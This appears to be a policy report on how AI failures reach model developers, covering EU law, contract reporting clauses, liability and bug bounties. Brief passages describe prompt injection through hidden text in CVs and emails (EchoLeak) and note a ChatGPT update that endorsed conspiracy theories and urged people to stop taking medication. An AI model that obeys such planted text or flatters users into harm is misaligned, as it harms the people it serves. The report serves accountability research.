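Failures often start outside the AI itself. *More than algorithms* (Lyell and colleagues, 2023) examined 266 reports of safety problems with devices that use machine learning. In 82%, the main contributor was a problem with the data that went into the device, such as a poor image. A similar problem occurs when a PDF converter drops a line from a CV before the text reaches the model. Mistakes by people using the devices accounted for only 7% of the events, but were about four times as likely to cause harm.

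Babic and colleagues also argue that the FDA's system suits physical devices better than AI. A broken pump is usually easy to recognise, but an AI tool can become less accurate because a hospital's patients differ from those in its training data. Each mistake may look like an ordinary error of judgement, so someone would have to compare many cases to detect the decline.

### How well the comparison holds

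An AI application would probably get fewer useful reports than a medical device under the same rules, for several reasons:

| | Medical device | AI application |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the product | A label with the maker's name, a model number and often a serial number | Often no mention of the model or its version |
| Changes after sale | The maker can often recall or inspect the same physical unit | The developer or host may replace the model without the user noticing |
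| Who notices failures | Mostly trained staff | Often members of the public with no training |
| Who has to report | A limited number of hospitals and similar facilities | Potentially every business that uses AI |

A European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite shows the same pattern as the grocery surveys. Consumers who reported product problems told shops or service providers 81% of the time, manufacturers 26% and government agencies 10%. The share of reports that go to an AI model's developer could be much lower.

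AI has one large advantage because the application can save evidence automatically. A nurse who reports a faulty pump may have to reconstruct its settings from memory, whereas a software firm can attach the prompt, the model's version and the exact answer if it has kept them. Software can also compare thousands of answers without waiting for a person to notice a problem. Hospitals' experience is therefore a better guide to how often people will report AI failures than to how much a good report could contain.

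Reporting laws can also reduce harm without passing information up the supply chain. Wei and Heim describe research which found that US laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. The companies may have improved their security to avoid reporting a breach. A similar law could make a software firm test its hiring assistant more carefully, even if the model's developer never received a report.

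### The EU's rule for faulty components

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for products sold in the EU that contain software or connect to a network. Under Article 13(6), a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must report it to whoever makes or maintains that component. The duty covers open-source components, whose maintainers may be volunteers with no contract with the manufacturer. The manufacturer must also fix the problem in its own product. If it has written a fix for the component, it must share the code or documentation with the component's maker.

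The duty to share repairs would help in the hiring example, where the software firm could fix its own assistant and leave the insurer and the hospital with the fault. Under a rule like Article 13(6), the firm would have to report the fault and share what it learned about correcting it.

The component rule applies from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers have had a separate duty since 11 September 2026 to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. They report to a national cybersecurity team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and must send a first warning within 24 hours.

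A wrong or harmful answer would not normally count as a vulnerability. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. The result depends on whether someone could use the flaw to attack the product or its users:

| Failure | Is it a vulnerability? |
|---|---|
| The model reads eight years of experience as eight months | No, because nobody is exploiting anything |
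| A toy answers a child's innocent question with dangerous advice | Probably not |
| An applicant hides text in a CV that makes the assistant give it a high score | Probably, because the applicant is manipulating the system |
| Hidden instructions in an email make an assistant reveal private data, as in EchoLeak | Yes |

A lawyer might argue that a dangerous answer counts as a cyber threat, because EU law defines the term broadly enough to include events that could harm a system's users. But a threat would still have to exploit the flaw, and when a model misreads a table, no attacker is involved.

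It is also unclear how the rule would apply to a model on someone else's servers. If a toymaker put a downloaded model inside its toy, the model would be a component like any other software. But FoloToy's bear relied on a model that OpenAI had built for general use. The Act covers remote processing as part of a product when the manufacturer designed the software, or when someone else designed it under the manufacturer's responsibility. A toymaker could argue that a general-purpose model does not meet this condition. A hiring assistant that employers use only through a website may fall outside the Act for a similar reason.

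The Act requires reports to go to the right recipient, but it doesn't cover the kinds of failure in most of the examples here. Lawmakers could keep the same recipient and broaden the definition of a reportable failure, but a wrong answer is harder to recognise than a flaw that an attacker can exploit. Without a limit, a software firm might have to report every mistake a model made.

### Proposals for an AI reporting system

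Researchers have proposed broader reporting systems for AI that borrow from medicine, aviation and cybersecurity. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, examined 11 US systems for reporting "adverse events", a term from medicine for harmful or unexpected outcomes. They recommend compulsory reports for a narrow set of severe events and voluntary reports for less serious harm. Core AI developers would have to report the severe events, because they know most about how their models work. Companies that build on the models, and their users, could report voluntarily.

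Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, a study Governor Gavin Newsom requested. SB 53 cites that study and combines the two kinds of report in much the same way.

This division puts the duty on a company that may never hear about the harm. The FDA's rules, which Gailmard and colleagues use as a precedent, require reports from hospitals and importers as well as manufacturers. Congress added the hospitals' duty in 1990, and an AI reporting system with no equivalent would omit that part of the precedent.

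Gailmard and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They warn that reports are useful only if the people making them can tell when a reportable event has occurred. They suggest varying reporting duties by a company's size, expertise and access to the model's output. A large bank might then have to report some failures that a small shop would not.

Wei and Heim studied reporting in nine industries and argue against using one system for every purpose. A system can help companies learn from mistakes or hold them responsible for harm, but these aims often need opposite rules. If the software firm expects a fine for admitting that its assistant rejected qualified applicants, it will probably say as little as possible. But applicants may feel that the firm has escaped responsibility if the government promises not to punish anyone.

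US aviation separates collecting reports from enforcement. Pilots and other staff can report mistakes to a voluntary system that NASA runs for their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. NASA removes names from the reports, and the regulator generally can't use them to punish the people who sent them. The system has received more than 2 million reports since 1975.

An attempt to copy the aviation reporting system for railways was much less successful, with only 23 of about 800 railway companies taking part. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be as cooperative as airlines, because they compete intensely and have been reluctant to share technical details. AI failures also occur in many industries at once, while the aviation system covers only one.

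### Cost and noise

A broad duty could produce more reports than anyone can read. The US AI Safety Institute, which has since changed its name, had a budget of $10 million in 2024, according to Gailmard and colleagues. If reviewing one report cost $500 and Anthropic's nearly 12,000 largest customers each sent two a year, the reviews would cost about $12 million. That exceeds the institute's whole budget, and it doesn't include reports about other developers' models.

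Cost estimates vary between reporting systems. Bommasani and colleagues say that running a compulsory reporting system for cyber incidents and reviewing the reports could cost the US government billions of dollars over ten years, although they expect the benefits to be larger. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) argues that a reporting system for AI needn't require massive new spending, because the government could start small and work with other organisations. Both could be right, since investigating reports costs much more than collecting them.

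Compulsory reporting can fail even when the government funds it. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance with a requirement to report bad reactions to vaccines. They expect reporting to work best when companies and regulators both want to solve the problem, or when the law protects companies that report.

A narrow definition of what must be reported keeps the number of reports manageable, but companies can exploit any vagueness in it. Wei and Heim describe car manufacturers telling a US safety regulator that defects didn't exist or didn't affect safety. One manufacturer later recalled its cars over the same issues. Some state data-breach laws exempted encrypted data, and companies stayed silent even when thieves had also taken the key. Consumers' complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

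The new state AI laws may have a similar weakness. They don't count a risk as catastrophic if the harm comes from a model combined with other software and the model did not "materially contribute". This spares developers from reporting other companies' mistakes. But when a failure involves a model, a host's software and a firm's instructions, the developer has to judge whether its model materially contributed, and the developer may have the strongest incentive to decide that it didn't.

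Reports are also hard to interpret without knowing how much people use a product. Gailmard and colleagues call this the problem of base rates. Take two invented hiring tools:

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of wrong summaries | 50 | 10 |
| CVs read | 10,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Reports per million CVs | 5 | 100 |

Tool A has five times as many reports as Tool B, but Tool B has 20 times as many per CV read. A regulator that had only the report counts in the first row would investigate the wrong product. The rates could still mislead if Tool B's customers were better at noticing mistakes.

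This information would reach the model's developer only if someone combined reports from different applications and sent them upstream. Bommasani and colleagues list "upstream actors" as possible recipients of such summaries, and suggest that agencies could share anonymised findings with other companies. They also call for a system to send outside researchers' reports of AI flaws to every company that needs to act, and think it could carry reports of harm too.

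The US Coast Guard already runs a service of this kind, the National Response Center, which takes reports of oil spills, railway accidents and other emergencies and forwards each one to the responsible agency. A similar centre for AI could spare the employer the work of finding the model's developer. But the centre would still need to know which model the hiring assistant used, and the employer might have to ask the software firm.

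## What could contracts require?

A contract could require an AI developer's customers to report failures to the developer, and require the developer to respond and warn other customers. The standard terms of Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon's cloud company, AWS, don't do this. Such a clause would fit on a page, but companies have reasons not to sign it. The business that reports a fault bears the cost while every other customer benefits, and an injured person's lawyer may later obtain the report.

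### Current terms

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, customers can choose whether to send feedback, and Anthropic may use it without owing them anything. Customers must promptly tell Anthropic if they believe someone has compromised their account or if an attack on the account could affect the service. The software firm in the hiring example would have to report a stolen password, but not a model that misreads CVs. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, dates this version to 17 June 2025.

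OpenAI has similar rules. On 30 April 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for US federal agencies, approved a federal edition of OpenAI's services agreement. In it, OpenAI requires customers to report unauthorised access, makes them solely responsible for judging whether an output is accurate, and does not promise "that defects will be corrected". The standard agreement OpenAI used from May 2025 had the same terms. According to ConductAtlas, the current standard version is dated 1 January 2026.

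OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, allow ChatGPT users to report custom chatbots that break the company's rules. The section on the API provides no similar way for customers to report a model's wrong answers.

Under its customer agreement, updated on 1 June, AWS (2026) offers no support to its customers' end users unless a separate agreement requires it. Customers must also cover AWS's losses if a dispute with an end user leads to a claim against AWS. Under separate service terms dated 11 May, AWS (2026) can require a customer to help find the source of a problem, but only if AWS believes the customer's content may have caused the problem.

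Microsoft's code of conduct for AI services (version 2.0, dated 1 April 2025) goes further, requiring customers to give users a way to report abuse or other issues and to respond reasonably. But Microsoft asks customers to tell it only about suspected abuse, illegal use and similar violations, so a shop could comply by answering the mattress buyer's complaint without telling Microsoft.

| Terms | Version | What the customer must or should report | Promise about the output |
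|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 17 June 2025 | A compromised or attacked account | None, because output comes "as is" |
| OpenAI, federal edition | 30 April 2026 | Unauthorised access | The service will match its documentation, but outputs may be wrong |
| AWS | 1 June 2026 | No general duty to report failures | None, because the service comes "as is" |
| Microsoft, code of conduct | 1 April 2025 | Suspected abuse or violations | Outside the code's scope |

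Confidentiality rules allow the software firm to report its own outputs, because Anthropic, OpenAI and AWS all treat outputs as the customer's property or content. But the rules restrict what the recipient can do with the report. AWS promises not to disclose a customer's content to third parties unless the law requires it, so AWS would probably need the firm's permission to forward a misread CV to the model's developer.

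*Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a 2025 report by Pratt and Tanjaya for Partnership on AI, lists contracts, privacy and competition among the reasons companies don't share what they learn after a model's release. It also describes "finger-pointing" where nobody has agreed who is responsible. The report recommends data-sharing agreements but doesn't draft one.

### A reporting clause

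An illustrative clause could have nine parts:

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The customer reports a failure if it has reason to suspect the model and the failure either caused serious harm or recurs in a test. Every three months it sends a count of other unexplained failures. |
| Deadline | The customer has 24 hours to report serious harm and five working days to report other failures. |
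| Contents | The customer sends the information an engineer needs to start investigating, as far as it has it. |
| Contact | Each company names a technical contact for reports. |
| Evidence | Each company keeps its records of the failure for 180 days after the report. |
| Permission | The developer may use redacted excerpts to reproduce, repair and test for the fault, but for nothing else. |
| Answer | The developer acknowledges the report within two working days and gives its findings within 20. |
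| Warning | The developer warns other customers that use the affected version within five working days of confirming the fault. |
| Onward duty | Each company puts the same duties into its contracts with its own customers and suppliers. |

### When to report

The "reason to suspect" trigger is meant to make the software firm report faults that it would otherwise fix in its own product without telling anyone. The firm's lawyer would object that the phrase is vague, and that the firm would breach the contract whenever an engineer overlooked something. Requiring a report when a failure recurs in a test would be clearer, although a firm could avoid reporting by not testing.

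Another option is to require a report only after a set number of similar failures. This would keep out flukes, but it would also lose rare faults. In the earlier example of 100 identical mistakes spread at random over 200 businesses, the threshold makes a large difference, even if every business notices every mistake:

| Similar failures needed for a report | Businesses that would report |
|---|---|
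| 1 | 79 |
| 2 | 18 |
| 3 | 3 |

At the complaint rates used earlier, the 200 businesses would receive only five complaints in total, so a threshold of two would usually produce no reports. The three-monthly count avoids this by letting the developer add up single cases. It needs specific categories, such as "wrong date taken from a document", because the developer couldn't tell whether five reports of "bad answer" described the same failure.

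The deadline is meant to get the report to the developer before the developer deletes the exchange, normally after about 30 days. A lawyer would ask when the deadline starts running, since a support agent may have read the complaint weeks before an engineer did. The contract could start it when the technical contact learns of the failure. That is fairer to the firm, but if an agent files a complaint under "returns" and the technical contact never sees it, the deadline never starts running.

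### What to send and keep

Contracts could specify what a failure report must contain, so that it doesn't shrink to "the model is bad at CVs" as it passes between companies. AWS already requires something similar for a different purpose. Customers who publish a test of its services must include everything needed to repeat the test and give AWS the same information.

The firm's lawyer would object that the firm's instructions to the model are a trade secret. The firm could often send a shorter prompt that still produces the mistake. If only the full prompt reproduces it, the companies need a safe way to share that prompt.

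*Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* (Hacker, Engel and Mauer, 2023) proposes a legal duty to share information along the AI value chain. The proposal draws on pre-trial discovery in the United States, where each side must hand over relevant evidence but a judge can limit who sees trade secrets. A contract could use the same method. For example, it could allow only named engineers at the developer to read the prompt and bar them from using it to build a competing hiring tool.

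Contracts could require a named contact for failure reports, so that the reports go to people who can act on them. Anthropic's terms provide an email address for formal notices under the contract, but engineers may not read what arrives there. A lawyer might worry that a report would count as received while the contact was on holiday. A shared mailbox that several engineers monitor would solve this.

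The duty to keep evidence stops routine deletion during an investigation. Current terms can also speed up deletion. Anthropic must promptly destroy a customer's confidential information on request, with narrow exceptions, and OpenAI normally deletes a customer's content within 30 days after the customer's agreement ends. A customer that reports a fault and then leaves could therefore cause OpenAI to delete the evidence.

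An older OpenAI agreement, the *Business Terms*, included a preservation clause. A company that wanted the other side to cover a legal claim had to help investigate it, including by "preserving and sharing the applicable Customer Content". The May 2025 agreement still required cooperation but dropped those words.

Lawyers on both sides would point out that a court could also obtain records kept for an engineer. Keeping a rejected applicant's CV for longer may conflict with EU privacy law, which requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need. The duty to keep records could cover a fictional CV that reproduces the mistake, and the original only if no fictional CV does. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the developer would have no exchange to keep, so the duty would fall mainly on the customer.

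A contract could resolve an ambiguity in the current terms by letting the developer use excerpts attached to fault reports. OpenAI, for example, may use feedback without restriction but needs a customer's explicit agreement to use that customer's content to improve its services. A CV and a wrong summary attached to a fault report could count as both feedback and content, so an engineer might reasonably hesitate to add them to the developer's permanent tests.

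A lawyer would object that the software firm has no right to share the applicant's CV. The employer controls that data, so its contract with the firm would have to allow the firm to share redacted excerpts, and someone would have to check the redaction.

If an application uses one developer's model to summarise the CV and OpenAI's to score it, a failure report to the first developer might include OpenAI's output. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit customers from using its outputs as training material or corrections for models meant to compete with its own. A contract that lets the first developer use the report only to reproduce and repair the fault may therefore not be enough to comply if the repair involves training.

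Customers also need permission to test. OpenAI's policies ban "unsolicited safety testing" but allow model evaluation within certain limits. A shop that repeatedly asked its assistant whether a folded duvet can cover an electric blanket might not know which rule applied. Microsoft lets customers of its face-recognition services try to recreate a failure before reporting it, for instance when they can't share the original image. The reporting clause could give customers the same permission for prompts.

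### The developer's duties

Software firms will soon stop sending careful reports if they never get an answer. The clause therefore requires the developer to say whether it reproduced the fault, failed to reproduce it, found the cause elsewhere or needs more evidence. It doesn't require the developer to repair the fault, because the developer's lawyer would almost certainly reject that term.

The developer would also object to the cost. If each of Anthropic's nearly 12,000 largest customers sent one report a month, and each report took two hours to investigate, the work would take nearly 24,000 hours a month, or about 150 full-time engineers working 160 hours each. Software could run most of the reported prompts automatically and group the duplicates, so that engineers would investigate only the cases it could not resolve. The developer might insist on a monthly limit for each customer, except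 for reports of serious harm.

A duty to warn would get the information to the insurer and the hospital that use the same model as the software firm. OpenAI already makes a similar promise to email customers if an update materially reduces what the service can do, and they can then end their contracts. The promise doesn't cover a fault that has been in the model since its release.

A developer's lawyer would object that wider warnings could show attackers how to exploit a weakness, and could frighten customers about a fault that affects almost none of them. The developer could withhold details of exploitable faults until it has a fix, and send the other warnings only to customers using the affected version. It should leave out the name of the firm that reported the fault, because the firm won't want competitors to know that its hiring tool misread CVs.

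Developers would also have to stop punishing customers for what they reveal. OpenAI's policies prohibit automating high-stakes employment decisions without human review. If nobody at the employer read the rejected applicants' CVs, OpenAI could learn from an honest account of the harm that the employer, a customer of the software firm, had broken this rule. The May 2025 agreement allowed OpenAI to suspend customers for such violations, as it suspended FoloToy.

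A contract could bar the developer from suspending a customer solely for what the customer disclosed in an honest report. The developer would object that customers could then confess to anything and carry on, so the contract could still allow suspension if the customer hadn't stopped the reported practice or if people were still in danger.

### Passing the duty on

The software firm can't report a mistake that the employer never mentions, so the same duty has to appear in the employer's contract. Companies already pass other duties along this way. Anthropic's customers must warn their own users that factual statements may be wrong. Under the GDPR, a processor that hires another processor must bind it to the same data protection duties.

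The employer's lawyer may object that a company with no engineers can't judge whether a model is at fault. The employer's version of the clause could require it only to send the software firm the complaint, the summary and the CV if the summary and CV disagree. A cloud host would need a different version, requiring it to forward reports and to have permission to do so.

Each contract also binds only the companies that sign it, so if the employer didn't report a failure, the developer normally couldn't enforce the employer's promise to the software firm. If 60% of companies at each of three links adopted the clause independently of the other links, about 22% of chains (0.6³) would have it throughout.

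### The hiring example under the clause

Suppose every company in the hiring example has signed:

- **Day 1.** The assistant changes eight years of experience to eight months, and the employer rejects the applicant.
- **Day 10.** She asks why. A recruiter compares the summary with her CV and writes to the software firm's technical contact.
- **Day 12.** An engineer confirms that the correct text reached the model, then runs a fictional CV with the same layout 30 times. Three summaries say "eight months".
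- **Day 16.** The software firm sends the developer the fictional CV, its instructions to the model and the request identifier of the original exchange.
- **Day 17.** The developer acknowledges the report and saves its record of the exchange, which it would otherwise have deleted about two weeks later.
- **Day 40.** The developer confirms that the model sometimes takes a number from the wrong column.
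- **Day 45.** It warns its other customers, and the insurer and the hospital check their own tools.

Much still depends on the applicant asking why she was rejected. If she hadn't asked, a recruiter or an automatic check would have had to find the mistake. The clause also doesn't require the employer to reconsider her application.

### Who pays for a report?

The software firm does most of the work but gets little of the benefit. Suppose its report takes six hours of an engineer's time at €80 an hour, and a repair to the model is worth €100 to each of 200 customers:

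- Cost to the software firm: 6 × €80 = €480.
- Benefit to the software firm: €100.
- Benefit to all 200 customers: 200 × €100 = €20,000.

The report is worth about 40 times what it costs, but the software firm loses €380 by sending it. The firm could instead spend an hour adding an instruction to its own prompt. Some other customers may also sell hiring tools, in which case the firm would be paying to improve its competitors' products.

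The developer could change this by giving the firm €500 of free usage for each fault it confirms. That would leave the firm €120 better off, and the developer would get a tested example of a fault that affects its other customers. Paying only for confirmed faults would discourage careless reports, but the developer would be deciding which claims it has to pay for.

OpenAI says customers can opt in to share their API traffic for training, and in 2025 it offered selected customers free daily usage for doing so. Such an offer rewards the volume of traffic and doesn't require anyone to identify wrong answers. It also suits companies without sensitive data better than clinics or law firms. A credit for confirmed faults would instead pay for information about errors, which is scarcer, and a clinic could earn the credit by demonstrating a fault with a fictional patient record.

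### Product liability

Companies also fear that a report will help someone sue them. The EU's new Product Liability Directive will increase the number of AI failures that people can sue over. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software as a product, including software that runs in the cloud. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

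The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not cover the applicant's lost chance at a job, so it adds no pressure to report the misread CV. The customer burned by her electric blanket would have a better claim, but a recital excludes mere information from the definition of a product. A court might therefore have to decide whether the assistant's answer was information or the result of defective software.

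She may be able to sue the software firm as the manufacturer of the assistant and the model's developer as the manufacturer of a component. If both are liable, she can claim the full amount from either. The companies can't use contracts to limit what they owe her. Terms such as "as is" affect only how the companies split the bill.

Several of the directive's rules make it worthwhile for a developer to learn about faults:

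- A manufacturer can argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, but the test is the state of scientific and technical knowledge, not what the company happened to know.
- A manufacturer that still controls its software can be liable for failing to provide an update needed for safety. A report gives it the chance to make one.
- The injured person doesn't have to show that the developer knew of the defect, so avoiding reports offers less protection than it would in a negligence case.

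Other rules may make people more cautious about what they write. If the burned customer presents a plausible claim, a court can order the companies to disclose relevant evidence. If they refuse, it must presume that the product was defective. An earlier report of the same dangerous answer would be very useful to her. Confidentiality clauses wouldn't prevent its disclosure. Anthropic's, for example, allows disclosure under a court order.

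Reports could also set the companies against each other. A component's maker can escape liability if the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the product manufacturer's instructions. The software firm would therefore want a dated report showing that the model was at fault, while the developer would want to reply that the firm's prompt was. Both might ask their lawyers to write the messages, which would then take longer to send and be less useful to engineers.

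Even if the software firm proves its case, it may not recover much. Suppose it pays the burned customer €80,000 and then claims that money from the developer, which it paid €6,000 in fees over the past year. Anthropic's terms generally limit each side's liability to the previous 12 months' fees. If a court applied a similar limit here, the firm would get back at most €6,000.

The directive will probably give developers more reason to want reports than it gives customers to write them. A standard form could reduce the risk for customers by asking for the prompt, the output and the test results, but not for an opinion on the cause. The contract could also state that a report is not an admission of fault. A court could still read the report, but it wouldn't contain the customer's speculation about its own liability.

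### What large buyers have obtained

Governments are better placed than most customers to demand a reporting clause. The EU's model clauses for public bodies that buy AI, updated in March 2025, come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. Under the full version, a supplier that has reason to think its system no longer meets the contract's requirements must correct the system and inform the public body. The supplier must also support logging and help explain individual results.

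If a city council bought its housing benefit assistant on these terms, it could require the supplier to correct and explain the wrong answer about savings. But the clauses bind only the council and its supplier, so the developer of the underlying model would have no duties unless the supplier had negotiated them separately. Article 25(4) of the AI Act similarly leaves fault reports to agreement.

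The US federal edition of OpenAI's agreement shows that standard terms can change for a large customer:

| Subject | Standard agreement, May 2025 | Federal edition, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims about the customer's application | The customer covers OpenAI's losses | Removed |
| Suspension for breaking OpenAI's policies | Allowed | Removed, though OpenAI can still suspend access in a security emergency or if the law requires it |
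| Limit on liability | 12 months' payments, with some exceptions | The same, but not for injury or death caused by OpenAI's negligence |
| Duty to report wrong answers | None | None |

Federal law generally bars agencies from making open-ended promises to cover another party's losses, so the first change doesn't show much about bargaining power. Still, an agency risks less than an ordinary customer if it reports a fault in its own application. But the edition doesn't require the agency to report faults or OpenAI to respond.

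In December 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-26-04, directing federal agencies that buy large language models to obtain a way for users to report outputs that violate the memorandum's principles of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. A factual error might count as a violation. But the vendor may be a reseller or an application provider, so a report to it may not reach the model's developer.

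### Where no contract applies

Small companies can't obtain such changes, and they can't add a reporting clause through an order form. The federal edition of OpenAI's terms voids any terms in a customer's purchase order, and AWS also rejects terms that customers add this way. Anthropic can change its terms with 30 days' notice, but any other amendment needs both sides' signatures. A small software firm would get the clause only if the developer offered it to every customer.

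A business that buys a model through a cloud host can still have a contract with the developer. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* lists models that come with the seller's own licence terms, including some that AI21 Labs sells itself. A developer could put a reporting clause in that licence, although AWS would still hold the records.

End users have no contract with the model's developer when they use another company's application, so they haven't agreed to report failures to it. The developer and the deploying business can promise each other to act on users' complaints, but users normally can't enforce those promises.

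A company that downloads an open model may accept a licence without dealing with the developer. The developer could use the licence to ask for fault reports, but often wouldn't know who had accepted it. The new Product Liability Directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If the software firm built its hiring assistant on such a model, the firm could be liable for injuries the assistant caused, while the model's developer would have no contractual duty to answer the firm's report.

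## Can users report failures to the developer directly?

Anyone can write to the developers of some AI models, but a person using another company's product will rarely know which developer to write to. Developers put their feedback buttons in their own chatbots, and most of their public forms are for security flaws or breaches of their rules. Researchers have built a form, FLARE-AI, that can send one report to several organisations, but they have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports. The person reporting must still name the model for the report to reach the right developer.

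### What the mattress buyer would find

Suppose the mattress buyer wants to tell the model's developer that the shop's assistant misread the returns table, and she happens to know that the developer is OpenAI. OpenAI explains how to report ChatGPT conversations, shared links, custom chatbots, advertisements and posts on its own forums. In ChatGPT, she would press the thumbs-down button and select "Safety or Legal concern". The shop's website would have such a button only if the software firm had built one, and reports sent through it might go only to the shop.

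Anyone can also use OpenAI's *Report Content* form, but it is for illegal content and possible violations of OpenAI's policies, and a chatbot's mistake about a shop's returns period is probably neither. The form asks for links to the content where available, and a chat on a shop's website may have no link that OpenAI could open.

The mattress buyer would have a better chance of reporting the failure to the developer if the assistant used Claude. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers people who use other companies' products built on Claude, and it includes an email address for reporting outputs that may be inaccurate, biased or harmful. But in *Report, block, and remove content from Claude*, Anthropic asks people who report safety issues to give enough detail for its staff to replicate them. The buyer could send her question and the answer, but not the software firm's instructions or the version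 of the table that reached the model.

Bug bounties mostly exclude wrong answers. Google (2023) excluded "hallucinations" and other factual errors, and pointed to a separate reporting channel in its AI products. The AI bounty programme Google launched in October 2025 also excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety rules, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* quotes Google asking people to report such problems through feedback in its products instead.

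In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a bounty for safety problems that are not security flaws. It mainly covers agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways to evade account restrictions. An attack that hijacks an agent through hidden text must work at least 50% of the time to qualify. OpenAI may consider other flaws that lead directly to harm and have a clear fix. These limits are reasonable for a programme that pays for each valid report, but they exclude failures such as a model misreading one table in ten.

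Most other companies offer less. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 companies whose products rely substantially on AI. They found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities, and only 48 companies mentioned AI problems in their policies. The share of policies that accepted a problem depended heavily on its type:

| Type of problem | Policies that accept it |
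|---|---|
| Copying a model by querying it | 90% |
| Inputs designed to fool a model | 80% |
| Hidden instructions that hijack a model | 71% |
| Harmful output | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 27% |
| Hallucinations | 17% |

These percentages can't refer to all 264 companies, because so few mentioned AI problems. Model developers were typically the clearest about what they accept, while companies that sell generative AI applications typically didn't mention AI problems. Users are therefore more likely to know the company whose policy doesn't mention them. The study also left out businesses that only put a chatbot on their website, such as the mattress shop.

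A report may also go unanswered. In September 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old girl and used OpenAI's form to report 20 harmful ChatGPT answers. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes one reply in two weeks, which didn't identify the report it answered. This was a single test from one account, and OpenAI could have acted on the other reports without replying. But the test used OpenAI's own product, an advantage that people using a model through another business don't have.

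Developers can respond quickly when many people complain in public. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users posted examples of it endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI reversed the update about a week later. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) suggests that likes and reposts on X helped by showing how many people had the same problem. An error such as a misread returns table is unlikely to attract that much attention.

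### Which model was it?

Users of a third-party product often can't find out which developer's model it uses. Anthropic requires customers who use Claude for high-risk advice or decisions, such as medical diagnoses or loan approvals, to tell the people affected that AI took part, but not to name Anthropic, Claude or the model. Anthropic accepts reports from these people, but they may have no way of knowing that they should write to Anthropic. The EU's transparency rule for chatbots also doesn't require businesses to name the developer or model.

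The mattress buyer could ask the assistant which model it uses, but the software firm might have told it to use the shop's brand name, and models can be wrong about their own identity. A determined user might try Parikh's method of identifying a model from forty one-word answers. The rejected job applicant could do neither, because she never exchanged a message with the hiring assistant.

The software firm may have good reasons to keep the model's name private. It might not want competitors to know how it built the assistant, or it might switch between models to save money. It could still pass the user's report to the right developer without telling the user who that is, but the report would then depend on the software firm again.

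### The survey behind FLARE-AI

Even people who know the model struggle to find the right form. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 reporting systems. Developers run four of them, and security organisations, incident databases and international bodies run or propose the rest. The table shows seven of these systems alongside FLARE-AI, the form that the researchers then built:

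| System | Whose AI it covers | What it accepts | Required fields | Total fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's security form | Anthropic's | Vulnerabilities | 5 | 9–20 |
| Google's AI bounty | Google's | Vulnerabilities | 8–9 | 10–12 |
| OpenAI's bounty | OpenAI's | Vulnerabilities | 4 | 7 |
| OpenAI's *Report Content* | OpenAI's | Safety incidents | 6–9 | 12–15 |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Anyone's | Security incidents | 18–20 | 28–45 |
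| MITRE ATLAS, a database of attacks on AI | Anyone's | All incidents | 15 | 53 |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone's | Incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities | 7 | 19 |
| FLARE-AI | Anyone's | Incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities | 6 | 17–30 |

A researcher who finds a flaw in several developers' models may have to fill in a different form for each. Eight of the 12 systems have some process for sharing reports with other organisations, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share them with competitors. Only three of the systems allow anonymous reports. Many of the AI researchers the team spoke to didn't know that OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels existed, so ordinary users are probably even less likely to find them.

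Most of the systems record only the model's name or leave other details to an open text box. Developers told the researchers that they also need the model's version, the user's location and how the user reached the model. An engineer who knows only that "Claude" deleted a database can't tell whether to examine Anthropic's own application or Cursor's instructions to the model.

Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Fourteen were academics and nine worked for AI developers or related technology companies. The others came from incident databases, security coordinators, bug-bounty platforms, and safety and policy groups. People who report flaws wanted a short form, but the organisations that receive the reports wanted more detail. Security researchers tested early versions of the form by reporting flaws they had already found. The problems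 they had led to changes such as adding an "unknown" option for the model.

The consultation had no separate group for companies that build products on other developers' models or for members of the public who use those products. The form may therefore be better suited to a researcher who has tested a model than to a shopper who has received a wrong answer.

### One form for several recipients

FLARE-AI builds on *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 proposal by Longpre and others for outsiders to report flaws in general-purpose AI. Dai and colleagues describe that proposal as a legal and policy overview with a sample reporting process. Like the proposal, FLARE-AI accepts a broad range of flaws, including undesirable effects unrelated to security, which would include a misread CV.

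Suppose the rejected applicant has discovered the mistake and knows which model made it. She would go through these main stages:

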